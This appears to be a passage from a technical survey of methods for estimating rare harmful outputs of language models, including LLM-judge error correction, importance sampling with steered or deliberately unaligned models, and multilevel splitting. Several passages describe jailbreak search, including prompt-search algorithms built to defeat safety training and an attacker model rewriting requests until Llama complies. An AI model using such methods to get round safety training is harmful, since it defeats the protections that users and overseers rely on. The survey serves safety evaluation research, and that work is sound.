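If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias:

p = (m − a)/(s − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, with s and a estimated from human-labelled answers. It works well when failures are common, but at a failure rate of 1 in a million it requires an extremely accurate value of a. With the numbers above, an estimate of a that is 10% too low makes the corrected p eleven times too high, and one that is 10% too high makes it negative. Even measuring a to within about 10% would require people to label about a million harmless answers.

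Knowing a exactly would not be enough either, because the number of false alarms varies by about 32 from one test of ten million answers to the next, and there are only 10 real failures. Getting the relative error down to 10% would take about 10 billion answers, compared with 100 million if there were no false alarms.

The correction is even less stable when the judge misses many failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction's variance grows as 1/(s − a)², which is a factor of 25 for a judge that catches only a fifth of failures. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses its corrected figures only as a check. Its main results are a lower limit, which counts only the violations that a program can verify, and an uncorrected total, which adds the violations found by the judge.

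### Why guided search finds the judge's mistakes

Importance sampling and splitting make flagged answers common, whether or not the judge was right to flag them. In Angell and colleagues' formula, the ideal proposal distribution is the tested model's distribution restricted to answers the judge flags as harmful. In the example, 99% of those are false alarms, so 99% of the draws from a perfect proposal would be too. Importance weights correct for how the tester chose the answers but not for the judge's mistakes, so the estimate would settle at 101 in a million with a very small reported error.

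An imperfect search can do worse if, for example, the judge gives high scores to refusals that repeat the harmful request in detail. Guided by these scores, the search will produce more and more such refusals and may drop answers that were becoming harmful. The judge's false alarm rate on ordinary answers is then a poor guide to its rate on the answers the search selects.

Dobi and colleagues face a similar difficulty, since Pinterest uses a risk score to decide which content to sample, and risky content may be harder to judge. They measure the judge's errors on a random subset of the same weighted sample, so the error rates apply to the content selected. When the estimate rises sharply, experts check the flagged items that influence it most, because one false alarm with a large weight can cause the whole increase.

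### What human review can repair

Reviewing every flagged answer removes the false alarms without needing to know a. In the example, people would read 1,010 answers and keep 10, which gives an estimate with a relative error of about 32%. To reduce that to 10%, they would need 100 real failures, which means reading about 10,100 flagged answers. A perfect proposal would produce those flagged answers from about 10,100 draws instead of 100 million, but people would still have to read them all.

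The reviewers must also be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would add 10 to the count and double the estimate. A second review of the confirmed cases would remove nearly all of these errors if the two reviewers did not make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues' correction treats human labels as correct, which is harder to defend when people disagree about what counts as harm.

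Wang and colleagues use a formula that separates what review can measure from what it cannot:

p = m × precision / sensitivity

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real failures. Reviewers can measure it directly, but only on answers from the distribution in question. In the example it is 1%, but the same judge would have a precision of 99.99% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

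Sensitivity depends on the failures the judge did not flag. If the judge caught half of the failures in the example, the other five would be among nearly ten million unflagged answers. Testers who reviewed 10,000 of those at random would find one of the five about once in 200 attempts, and finding none would rule out only rates of missed failures above 3 in 10,000. In practice, testers measure sensitivity on failures they already know about, which may be easier to recognise than those the judge misses in use.

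*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an agent that handled transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but without human labels, that result put no upper limit on the true defect rate.

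## Can a less safe language model help measure a safer one?

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that fails more often than the system under test, but in much the same ways. For a language model, one candidate is a copy of the model with its safety weakened. The copy writes harmful answers often enough to study, and importance weights correct the estimate for the difference between the copy and the original. In the first formal study of rare language model outputs, however, researchers changed the prompts instead of the model.

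### Rare tokens from random prompts

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark with known answers. They used three small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight prompt distributions, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts and counted how often the model produced each token next. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed about 65,500 model runs. In that many runs on random prompts, even the most common targets would appear less than once on average.

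The reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its reference value has a relative error of nearly 50%.

Both of their importance sampling methods use the target token's logit as the score. The simpler one, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token at each position in the prompt. If πᵢ(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, the new probability is

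qᵢ(v) ∝ πᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and sᵢ(v) estimates how much token v at that position raises the target's logit. T sets how strongly the proposal favours helpful tokens. At T = 1, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes e², or 7.4, times as likely compared with a token that has no effect.

ITGIS computes sᵢ(v) by averaging the gradient of the logit over prompts drawn from the proposal. Since the proposal depends on sᵢ(v), the method starts from the original distribution and alternately updates the two for 256 rounds of 256 prompts each. This resembles the cross-entropy method, except that each round fits the proposal to gradients instead of to the highest-scoring cases. The final estimate averages the weighted results of all the rounds.

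Because ITGIS treats every position separately, it would do badly if the target appeared only when the last two tokens of the prompt matched. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the prompt as a whole:

q(x) = π(x) · exp(S(x)/T) / Z

Here S(x) is the target's logit and Z is the average of exp(S/T) over the original distribution. MHIS draws from q by MCMC. Each step picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from an algorithm for finding prompts that defeat safety training. They point out that any such search can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate the importance weights.

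The importance weight here is Z/exp(S(x)/T), so the tester needs Z. Unlike a chain restricted to failures, this one also visits prompts that don't produce the target, so the average of exp(−S/T) over q is exactly 1/Z. The tester can estimate that average from the prompts already drawn.

### Estimating without finding a failure

ITGIS and MHIS both have to find prompts that produce the target token. Wu and Hilton give an example where finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but estimating the output's probability is easy. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. But the function behaves as if its outputs were random, so if the output has 256 bits, the chance that a random input produces the chosen output is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

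The third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), tries to estimate p without any sample that produces the target. It runs 65,536 random prompts and records the model's final activations for each, a list of 512 numbers from which the last step computes every logit. It splits each list into two uncorrelated parts, with the amount along one direction especially relevant to the target in the first part and everything else in the second. It then combines the first part from each prompt with the second part from every prompt. This gives 65,536², or 4.3 billion, artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target. Sorting the values avoids checking every combination.

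The gain from recombination depends on how evenly the two parts influence the outcome. If the target appears when their sum passes a threshold and both matter equally, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million needs only about 10,000 prompts. If the first part alone determines the outcome, recombining the parts doesn't help.

QLD also assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more prompts, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. They conclude that the independence assumption causes this limit, because the error from an uneven split should disappear with enough prompts.

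### Results and calibration

The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were off, calculated from the average squared error of their logarithms. The first row is for guessing the same well-chosen probability for every token. The second is for fitting a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
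|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal distribution | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

ITGIS gets worse as the models grow, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. MHIS, which allows for combinations, is the best method on the largest model, but its accuracy there varies a lot with the prompts. Its estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.7 on one distribution and about 10.5 on another. The main error measure, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, ranks the methods in the same order. It penalises underestimates more heavily, giving 6.7 to an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 to one that is ten times too high.

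All these figures come after a calibration that a tester could not carry out on an untested model, because it requires true probabilities. For each method and prompt distribution, Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate p̂ with a·p̂ᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to bring the estimates close to the true probabilities. They fitted each token's calibration to the true probabilities of all the other tokens. The calibration corrects a method whose estimates are consistently ten times too low, and b replaces estimates of zero, which were common. The table therefore shows how well each method tells rarer tokens from more common ones, but it shows much less about how close the raw estimates are to the true probabilities.

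The researchers also used known probabilities to choose T, but for 100 more common tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A tester could do the same with a moderate amount of computation.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single forbidden token is easy to filter out. The failures that worry people usually involve a whole answer, and for these failures researchers have turned to altering the model.

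### Sampling from a steered model

To estimate the per-prompt risk, Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a proposal model. They made this model from the tested one by activation steering, which here means shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with unsafe answers. A judge marks the harmful answers, and each of these counts toward the estimate according to its importance weight.

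Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but makes them less like those the original model would write. Two other settings make the proposal more like the original model. One blends the two models' probabilities at every token, and the other switches to the original model after a fixed number of tokens.

Angell's team chose all three settings with the criterion from the cross-entropy method. They drew answers to a tenth of the requests using random combinations of settings, weighted the harmful answers, and picked the combination that made those answers most probable. They then used it for every request. On all the models they tested, the chosen combination gave more accurate estimates than the other steering strengths they tried.

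With 1,000 answers per request, most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The researchers report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than naive sampling and can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked on flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, two kinds of failure that can follow innocent questions. The gain was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

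The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, which matter most here. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 ordinary answers contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference value has a relative error of 100%. The researchers also left out requests with a reference value of zero, so a request with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 would be included only if its reference value were at least ten times too high.

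Some of the estimates are far too small for this test to check. For one request, Phi-4's estimated risk was 5 in a trillion. That may be right, but the estimate could also be this low if the steered model wrote only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never give, and the sample missed the harmful answers Phi-4 is more likely to give.

The ranking of prompts has better support. For each of 100 requests, the team drew 100 ordinary answers to the original wording and 100 to whichever of 25 rewordings had the highest estimated risk. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor the same way, in a search where only the order of the cases matters.

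### How importance weights spread over a long answer

An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences in style between the models multiply along with the differences that make the answer harmful. Suppose both models choose between two synonyms at every position. The original model picks each one half the time, and the altered model picks the first 60% of the time. Each choice of the first synonym then multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each choice of the second multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.

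The average ratio is exactly 1, but the average squared ratio is 1.042. With each token in the answer, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.042 and the effective sample size shrinks by the same factor.

| Tokens in the answer | Median weight (average = 1) | Effective size of 10,000 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 6,650 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 170 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 3 |

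At 200 tokens, a few answers with very large weights strongly influence the estimate. A slight preference between synonyms is enough to make most tests give an estimate that is too low and an occasional test give one that is far too high.

Switching to the original model partway through an answer stops the spread from growing, because every later ratio is exactly 1. If the altered model writes only the first 20 tokens, the effective size in this example stays at about 4,400 however long the answer is. This works well when the opening largely determines whether the answer will be harmful, but it doesn't make failures more common if they begin later for reasons unrelated to the opening.

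Blending the models at every token protects less against large weights than mixing complete answers does. If half the probability of each token comes from the original model, no single token's ratio can exceed 2, but the product over 200 tokens can in principle reach 2²⁰⁰. Drawing half of the complete answers from the original model caps the weight of the whole answer at 2, as in the mixture Dietrich and colleagues use.

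Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds even more factors to the product. Angell and colleagues tested only models that don't do this. In their proposed extension, the weight includes a ratio for every reasoning token, even if the judge evaluates only the final answer.

### Training the altered model

Yang and colleagues control the spread of the weights while they build the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a small set of adjustments to the model's parameters:

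1. Draw 128 answers from the current altered model.
2. Score each answer with a search signal, a quantity that tends to rise with the chance of failure and that training can increase gradually.
3. Subtract a penalty for how far the altered model's token probabilities have moved from the original's.
4. Adjust the parameters to raise the average result.
5. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.
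6. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw fresh answers and compute the weighted estimate.

The reason for combining a signal with a penalty can be seen from the variance. If a share r of the altered model's answers are failures, the relative variance of an estimate from N answers is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how unevenly the altered model changes the probabilities of different failures, and it is zero if they all rise by the same factor. With r = 0.5 and D = 3, the bracket equals 7, so a relative error of 10% requires 700 answers. The search signal raises r, but left unchecked, it concentrates the model on a few easily found failures, which increases D. In the researchers' tests, too weak a penalty led to severe underestimates, and too strong a one left failures too rare to measure.

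The search signal can differ from the definition of the failure. For example, if the failure is the appearance of a certain word, the signal is the average log-probability of that word across all positions in the answer. A signal that also gives high scores to harmless answers only wastes draws, but one that misses some kinds of failure can leave them out of the estimate. When Yang's team used a model trained to produce one word to estimate the probability of events that also allowed or required other words, the errors grew in both cases.

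Tests of the method covered 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular token in an answer of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three words together, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier.

Checking a probability of 1 in a billion to within 10% by counting would take about 100 billion ordinary answers, but there is a shortcut when the event is the appearance of a particular token. At every position, the model computes the probability that the next token is the target. Adding these probabilities along an ordinary answer, up to the target's first appearance, gives an unbiased estimate of p even if the target never appears. About a million answers gave reference values with relative errors of around 1% for the rarest tokens. These events therefore don't need importance sampling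 and serve only as a test. No such formula exists for harmful answers in general.

The next table covers tokens on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. It shows how many answers each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column includes the time spent on training.

| Answer length | Iterative Unalignment | Naive sampling | Saving in computing time |
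|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 949 times |

For 50-token answers, the computing time for one estimate fell from about 25 days to 37 minutes. For 10-token answers, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 answers, compared with 135 million for naive sampling.

Training one altered GPT-2 takes as long as drawing about 46,000 ordinary answers. Naive sampling needs roughly 3/p answers for this accuracy, so for a single estimate the method saves time only when p is below about 1 in 15,000. This is consistent with the tests with three words in a fixed order, where the whole procedure took more than twice as long as naive sampling at a probability of 1 in 10,000 but was 35 times faster at 1 in 800,000. For the rarest profanity event on 10-token GPT-2 answers, which had a probability of about 1 in 12,000,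 training took longer than naive sampling would have, even though the estimate then needed only 64 answers instead of 35,000.

Events that can happen in more ways were harder to measure. When three words could appear in any order, the number of answers needed fell by at most a factor of 196, compared with 2,090 for a fixed order. The altered model has to cover all six orders when any order is allowed.

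Yang and colleagues count how many estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, because the usual measure, relative squared error, can make a poor method look good. Suppose a naive test is so small that it would produce only 0.01 failures on average. Its relative squared error is about 100. A method that always returned a tenth of the true probability would have a relative squared error of 0.81, and so would appear more than 100 times better. In the team's results, the estimates for a token with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion were the worst of all and mostly too low, yet that token showed the greatest improvement in relative squared error.

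Altering the model by training a shift in its activations gave smaller gains than training its parameters. Refitting the parameters to high-scoring answers with importance weights, as in the classical cross-entropy method, made three test tokens only 1.4 to 9 times more frequent. The rarest had a probability of about 2 in a million, so the altered model still almost never produced it.

### An altered model compared with a weaker agent

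The humanoid method of Uesato and colleagues relied on a similar assumption, but it used the weaker agents only to help choose the starting poses, and every fall in the estimate came from the finished humanoid. Here the altered model generates the failures, and the original model only calculates their probabilities. A few hundred answers can therefore be enough to estimate the rate of a failure that the original model would produce once in 100 million attempts. But the weight has a ratio for every token, whereas the humanoid's weight had only one, for the starting pose.

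An altered model may fail in ways that the original practically never does, for example by writing harmful but garbled text. Such answers have weights close to zero, so they don't inflate the estimate, but generating them wastes effort. If nine tenths of the altered model's failures are of this kind, the tester needs about ten times as many answers as if none were.

Failures that the original model has but the altered model rarely or never produces are more dangerous. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer to some request in 10 of every million attempts. In one of those it complies at once, and in the other nine it begins to refuse but then gives the information. A model steered away from refusing might comply at once in half of its answers and produce the second kind of failure in only 1 of 10,000. About 90% of tests with 1,000 answers would then contain no failures of the second kind.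 In those tests the estimate would be close to 1 in a million, a tenth of the true value, and the effective sample size would not reveal the error.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their penalty discourages the altered model from concentrating on a few failures, but it cannot recover kinds of failure that the search signal ignores. If ordinary sampling has found a few failures, a tester can at least calculate how probable each one is under the altered model. If one has a far larger importance weight than the others, the altered model undersamples it. The tester cannot run this check on failures that ordinary sampling never finds.

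The closest counterpart to the humanoid's earlier versions would be the same language model before its safety training, which neither team used. It would fail often without steering, but its general style would probably also differ from the safer model's, and over a long answer that difference would make the weights vary widely, as the synonyms did.

### Reweighting answers without a second model

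Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use methods from physics and chemistry that need no altered model. They sample whole answers from

q(x) ∝ π(x) · exp(b·S(x))

where π(x) is now the probability that the model gives answer x, S(x) is its score, and b sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores. At b = 0, this is the model's ordinary behaviour.

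The tester draws from this distribution by MCMC. Each step cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. Because the new ending comes from the original model, its probability cancels out of the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The chain accepts any answer with a higher score, and accepts a lower one with probability exp(b × the change in score). With b = 0.5, it accepts a drop of 2 in the score 37% of the time. The tester needs only a model that will continue a partly written answer, and doesn't need its token probabilities.

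The chains ran at ten strengths of b, for both high and low scores. A method called MBAR then combined the chains' answers with 200,000 ordinary ones. It treats all the answers as draws from a single mixture and solves for the unknown constants together, so that they are consistent with each other.

Dorman's team tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, with 100-token continuations of a story about a rhinoceros. One score was a readability index that rises with longer words and sentences. The method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling did with about the same number of generated tokens, and its confidence intervals in the tail were narrower. The team had no true values to check the estimates against. Doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust only the order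 of magnitude of the tail estimates.

Many of the answers with extreme scores consisted of long repetitions, such as a character's name that began "Trurururu" and went on for dozens of syllables. The index rates this as extremely hard to read because it is one very long word. The model gave these texts surprisingly high probabilities, although they are unlike its training stories.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with their own on five tokens, using 10-token answers from GPT-2 Small. They gave this method 1.38 times the computing time of Iterative Unalignment, including training. The probabilities are per million answers.

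| Reference value | Iterative Unalignment | Dorman and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 616 | 619 | 600 |
| 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.094 | 0 |
| 0.014 | 0.013 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to how the chain moves, since rewriting the end of an answer may never lead to an isolated failure. The settings probably contributed too. The chains produced the two most common tokens only 1.7 and 5.8 times as often as the original model, so the reweighting was weak. With a sixfold increase, the third token would have appeared about once in 128,000 answers. All five tokens had the same range of b, and stronger reweighting might have found more.

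### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead of searching. They measure the risk of each prompt in a test set and use the largest values to forecast the highest risk among the far greater number of prompts a model will receive in use. If a share F of prompts have a risk below some level, the chance that n prompts include at least one above it is 1 − Fⁿ. To forecast risks above the highest in the test set, they use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that the tail of a distribution usually follows one of a few standard shapes. As Angell and colleagues explain, measuring each prompt's risk by repeated sampling took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of a particular handwritten answer as a stand-in. The forecast also assumes that the trend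 among the riskiest test prompts continues, which would be false if a rare wording worked in some new way.

Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could replace the stand-in. They made 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, estimated the risk of each, and used 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. They used only the observed distribution of risks, so they could not predict a risk higher than any already seen, and a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

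## Does multilevel splitting work on prompts, activations and partial answers?

Splitting needs a score that rises as failure gets closer and something the tester can change a little at a time, but it doesn't need a second, less safe model. With language models, researchers have tried changing the prompt, the activations inside the model and the unfinished answer. The estimates are often roughly the right size, but splitting has mostly saved much less computation than on image classifiers.

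### Splitting on prompts

Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, applies splitting to the 200 random numbers from which their surrogate model generates each prompt. Each move changes these numbers slightly, which may replace some of the prompt's tokens. The tested model then answers the new prompt, and the chain keeps that prompt if the answer's score is still at or above the current level.

One score is the length of the answer, and an answer of 20,000 tokens or more usually counts as a failure. The other measures repetition:

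r = 1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄

Here D₂ is the number of distinct two-token sequences in the answer divided by the total number of two-token sequences. D₃ and D₄ are the same ratios for three- and four-token sequences. An answer fails if r is at least 0.99. For example, if D₂, D₃ and D₄ are all 0.2, r is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992.

The method first tries 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them fail, it reports that fraction and stops. Otherwise it draws 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. Each of these makes nine successive moves, which brings the population back to 1,000 and requires 900 answers per level. The table gives the results for two commercial models from early 2026, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

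| Model and reasoning effort | Levels (tokens), ending at the failure threshold | Estimated failure probability | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 492, 1,022, 2,243, 6,000 | 2.3 in 10,000 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 878, 1,719, 8,118, 20,000 | 3.4 in 10,000 | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 3,706, 20,000 | 131 in 10,000 | 1,900 |

In nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures, the model used every token on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Both models sample their answers, so the same prompt can get answers of different lengths. Splitting can still work if each prompt is kept with the answer it was scored on, because each case then includes the random answer as well as the prompt.

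For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, naive sampling with 3,700 prompts would produce about one failure. If every population in the splitting run consisted of independent draws, the estimate would have a relative error of about 17%, which naive sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to match. The real error is probably larger because the method aims to accept 30% of moves, so nine moves take a chain to only about three new prompts. Webb and colleagues gave each copy of an image up to 1,000 moves or more.

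Some of the results for open models suggest that the error is larger. Eshra and colleagues repeated four of the length tests with a higher threshold. Every answer longer than 100,000 tokens is also longer than 20,000, so the probability can't rise with the threshold. Yet the estimate rose from 9 in 1,000 at 20,000 tokens to 15 in 1,000 at 100,000 for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, and from 4 in 1,000 at 20,000 tokens to 8 in 1,000 at 32,768 for Qwen3-14B. Single estimates therefore seem uncertain by a factor of up to about two, unless the researchers also redrew the random map from numbers to prompts.

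They checked splitting against naive sampling in four settings, two for each kind of failure. In each setting, the average of five splitting runs fell within naive sampling's 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy for events rarer than these.

The choice of surrogate can matter far more than sampling error. When Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 served as its own surrogate, 55% of prompts led to an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, only 0.9% did, a 59-fold difference. For Mistral-7B, the same change raised the rate from 1.9% to 9.0%. Prompt length matters too. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimate for Qwen3-14B fell from 1.0% with 20-token prompts to 0.09% with 80-token prompts.

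Most of these failures were not very rare. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the length failure rates of ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which failed on all 200 prompts. Of the 40 main measurements on open models, 16 stopped after the first 200 prompts, and the lowest estimate was about 0.04%. Splitting saves the most work on much rarer events, but nobody has yet tested this method on them.

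### A learned score for jailbreaks

Length and repetition are easy to measure, but there is no obvious scale for how close an answer comes to a jailbreak, in which a user gets round the model's safety training. In *SCARCE*, Wang and colleagues learn a score for this from examples. One model repeatedly rewrites a request to get Llama-3.1-8B to comply, and an answer counts as a jailbreak if a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gives it more than an 80% chance of being unsafe.

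The researchers compress the judge's internal activations for each answer to 64 numbers, which give the answer a position in a 64-dimensional space. They calculate the score from that position. Splitting then moves points in this space without generating new conversations, so a run takes well under a second.

They tried six families of score. For each family, the table gives the best version's average error over five stages of the attack and several assumed shares of attackers.

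| Score | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Position along the direction in which answers vary most | 2.6% |
| Position along the line from harmless answers to jailbreaks | 2.8% |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | 17% |
| Distance from known jailbreaks, adjusted for spread | 57% |
| Logistic regression | 115% |
| The second score's line, rotated by 90° | 4,000% |

The rotated line had been the best score on MNIST. The adjusted distance had also been among the top five there, but on text it gave jailbreaks and other answers nearly the same values. Of the 64 dimensions, 56 contained almost only noise, which the adjustment magnified. Increasing the population from 20,000 to 500,000 left the estimates at about 0.7 times the reference value.

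Even small errors on harmless answers can ruin an estimate, because almost all users are harmless. Let η be the share of attackers. Wang and colleagues show that the relative bias is

((1 − η)/η) · (share of harmless users' answers above the threshold) / (share of attackers' answers above it)

If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and harmless answers pass the threshold a thousandth as often as attackers' answers do, the estimate is twice the true value. This may explain why logistic regression did badly even though it separated the labelled answers better than the two best scores did.

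The 2.6% error is less impressive than it sounds because the reference values were uncertain by an average of 28%. The close agreement also comes partly from the correction for precision and sensitivity, which were measured on labelled answers. On those answers, the correction turns the share above the threshold into exactly the observed share of jailbreaks, whichever score the tester uses. Consistent with this, the only error left in the bias formula comes from harmless users.

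The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which naive sampling can measure easily. Jailbreaks became rare only when the researchers multiplied this rate by η. A tester could get the same number by measuring the success rate with naive sampling and multiplying it by η.

The correction also has to match the attack. With the same score but a different style of attack, the old correction made the estimate about 42% too low. New labels reduced the error to 2.9%, but collecting them required examples of the new failures. On MNIST, where the learned score needed no such correction, splitting used 660,000 to 715,000 classifier runs per image, compared with a million for the naive reference.

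### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to the 512 final activations of the small models in Wu and Hilton's token benchmark, and leave the prompt out of the search. Their score is the same kind of margin that Webb and colleagues used on classifiers:

S(u) = (logit of the target token) − (highest logit among all other tokens)

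The model produces the target when S is above zero. The margin changes smoothly with the activations u, so it avoids the ties that answer lengths cause. Computing it requires only the last step of the model.

Splitting also requires the probability of each list of activations. The benchmark defines the probability of each prompt, but nobody has a formula for the activations that random prompts produce, so the researchers fit one, called the prior. They run 65,536 random prompts, record the activations, and transform them so that the 512 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then model each coordinate with a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution. A value more than 6 units from zero has a probability of about 1 in 540, compared with 1 in 500 million under a standard normal distribution.

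Each move follows the gradient of the prior π and adds random noise:

u′ = u + h · ∇ ln π(u) + √(2h) · ξ

h sets the step size, and ξ is a list of standard normal random numbers. The gradient pulls the case back towards common activations, which keeps the moves from drifting into regions the model almost never reaches. The gradients that Tit and colleagues used on images point towards the target, but this one does not. Instead, the method moves towards the target by raising the level and rejecting any move that takes the margin below the current level. It accepts or rejects the remaining moves by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

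The population is 2,000, about 40% of cases survive each level, and every copy makes 900 moves. Estimating a token probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels and 40 million evaluations of the model's last step. An estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD, which recombines parts of recorded activations, and 3 to 7 times as long as with ITGIS and MHIS, which search over prompts.

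Repeated runs give similar estimates even when those estimates are wrong. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 combinations of token, model and prompt distribution. Estimates for the same token typically differed by less than 26% from run to run. But the ratio of estimate to true value varied from token to token by a typical factor of between 5 and more than 1,000, depending on the model and the prompts. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance, so a tester who looked only at the agreement between runs would have been far too confident in the estimates.

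Poor mixing doesn't seem to be the cause. In the runs the researchers examined, the margin lost most of its dependence on earlier moves after 9 to 13 moves, a small fraction of the 900. The prior is a more likely cause. For hexadecimal prompts, the hardest of the eight distributions, they changed the prior and counted how many of 12 tokens had estimates at least 1,000 times too low.

| Prior for each coordinate | Share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
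|---|---|
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom (the setting used) | 8% |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

A t distribution with five degrees of freedom also reduced the share to 0%. It lets all the coordinates become extreme together, a pattern that separate distributions for each coordinate can miss. In these cases splitting may have measured the target's probability under the fitted prior quite accurately, but that prior didn't match the activations real prompts produce. Some of the activations splitting reaches may not correspond to any prompt.

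### Zero estimates and the cost of underestimating

Parulekar and Liu removed the calibration that had hidden estimates of zero in the original benchmark results. ITGIS and MHIS often find no prompt that produces the target, so without calibration they often return zero, which gives an infinite error on Wu and Hilton's main measure. The new measure keeps the penalty finite:

L = p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

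The integral runs from the true probability p to the estimate p̂. The small constant ε limits the penalty for an estimate of zero, and α sets how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. With α = 1.5 and ε close to zero, the penalty is 2.96 for an estimate ten times too low or ten times too high. With α = 2, it is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one, the same as on the original measure.

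| Average loss | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

With calibration, ITGIS and MHIS were more accurate than QLD. Without it, they rank last, largely because some of their estimates are zero. If the true probability is 1 in 10 million, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 330 with α = 1.5 and about 300,000 with α = 2. The exact losses depend on ε. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD that had worsened its results, so removing the calibration isn't the only change.

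Splitting has a lower loss than QLD with α = 1.5, although the two are nearly tied on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD does clearly better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and this loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. Splitting's estimates are less biased overall, but a few are far too low, and those few make up most of its average loss. On the two-layer model, hexadecimal prompts alone account for more than 90% of splitting's loss with α = 2.

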